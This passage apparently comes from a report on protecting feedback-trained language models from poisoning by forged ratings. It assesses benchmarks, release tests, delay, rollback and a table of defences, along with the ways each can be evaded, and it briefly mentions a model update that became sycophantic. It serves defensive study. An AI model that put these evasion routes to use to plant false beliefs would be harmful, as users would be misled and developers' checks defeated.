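A general benchmark is a poor test of whether a model has learned a false claim. When Hillel and colleagues put the claim about wags directly into the training data, the model chose it in 97% of multiple-choice questions, but its score on TinyMMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. A benchmark can't detect a false belief that none of its questions mention. Even if one question in 1,000 did, a wrong answer would lower the score by only 0.1 percentage points, well within the sampling error of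 1.5 points for a score of about 63%.

Tests built from real prompts can also miss the poisoning. Meta's fixed set for comparing models had 10,000 prompts. If one message in 100,000 concerns the forged subject, a random set of that size has a 90% chance of containing no such message. If the reward model that scores the answers was trained on the same forged heart reactions, it may rate the poisoned model higher.

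The company can use the feedback to choose better questions. Before each release, it could list the subjects whose ratings rose unusually, ask the old and new models about each, and have people review the answers that changed. False alarms matter much less here than when deciding whom to ban. If 135 topics stand out by chance in a week, the company has to ask a few hundred extra questions, and nobody loses an account. This check would probably catch the wag if it appeared in ordinary answers, but could miss a change in tone or one that appears only for certain users.

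Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also miss a gradual change. Suppose a model repeats a false claim 5% of the time, and each update adds 0.1 percentage points. Detecting one update's change at two standard errors takes about 380,000 answers from each model. After 134 updates, the rate is above 18%, and about 50 answers from each are enough to distinguish the latest model from the first. A company that updates often should keep an old model as a fixed reference.

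### Delay, short cycles and rollback

Waiting before training gives the company time to find fake accounts and discard feedback from the accounts it removes. The NATO centre checked its fake accounts after five weeks. If the company waited that long, an attacker who needed 40 accounts to survive would pay about €5.70 instead of €3.44 at Facebook's price and removal rate, and about €715 instead of €28.60 at VKontakte's. Delay therefore helps a company much more if it is already good at finding fakes.

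A five-week delay would defeat the purpose of Cursor's five-hour loop. In five hours, a company can run automated tests and compare the new version with older ones, but it can't detect most fake accounts, survey users a week later, or find out whether an edit lasts. Training doesn't have to be that fast. One round of Meta's reinforcement learning took 256 graphics processors one to two days, and a few days of human review would not have changed the schedule much.

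A company that wants short training cycles can still use evidence that arrives later. It might give immediate reactions a small weight, then increase that weight for accounts and edits that still look genuine after several weeks. Some poisoned versions of the model could reach users in the meantime, so the company would also need a way to roll them back.

Rollback means returning to a version from before the attack. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o within days, but millions of people could see that the model had become sycophantic. A narrow falsehood might go unnoticed for months, and going back that far would also undo the honest improvements made since. A company would do better to retrain from the old version without the forged feedback, which is possible only if it has recorded which account supplied each example. It must also replace any reward model trained on the forgeries, or the next round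 of training could bring the falsehood back.

The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What it assumes | What has been tested | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per account | Accounts are costly | Market prices of accounts | The attacker buys more accounts |
| Earned influence | A later, reliable verdict on each rating | Mathematical proof for recommenders | The forger earns credit honestly, then spends it on one claim |
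| Median of raters | Most raters are honest and rate often | Mathematical proof for simple rewards | Sybil accounts become the majority |
| Noise-corrected DPO | Random flips at a known rate | GPT-2 Large with 40% random flips | Coordinated labels, which it can amplify |
| Trimming | A known maximum number of flips | Small ranking models with 5–30% flipped | Targeted flips survive, and honest data is lost |
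| Splitting and voting | Forgeries reach few of the models | Models with 1–4 billion parameters and 10% poison | Too many forgeries for the guarantee, and high running costs |
| Other rewards, raters and surveys | The attacker can't fake the second signal | Meta's combined rewards, without a deliberate attack | People believe the false claim |
| Lasting edits | Bad code gets removed | Cursor's live trials, without a deliberate attack | Insecure code that works stays in place |
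| Release tests | The questions cover the forged subject | TinyMMLU, which missed the false claim | Narrow, gradual or targeted changes |
| Delay | Fake accounts reveal themselves in time | Account removal on seven social networks | Accounts that survive the wait |
| Rollback | Somebody notices, and clean versions exist | OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update | Late discovery, or a poisoned reward model left in use |
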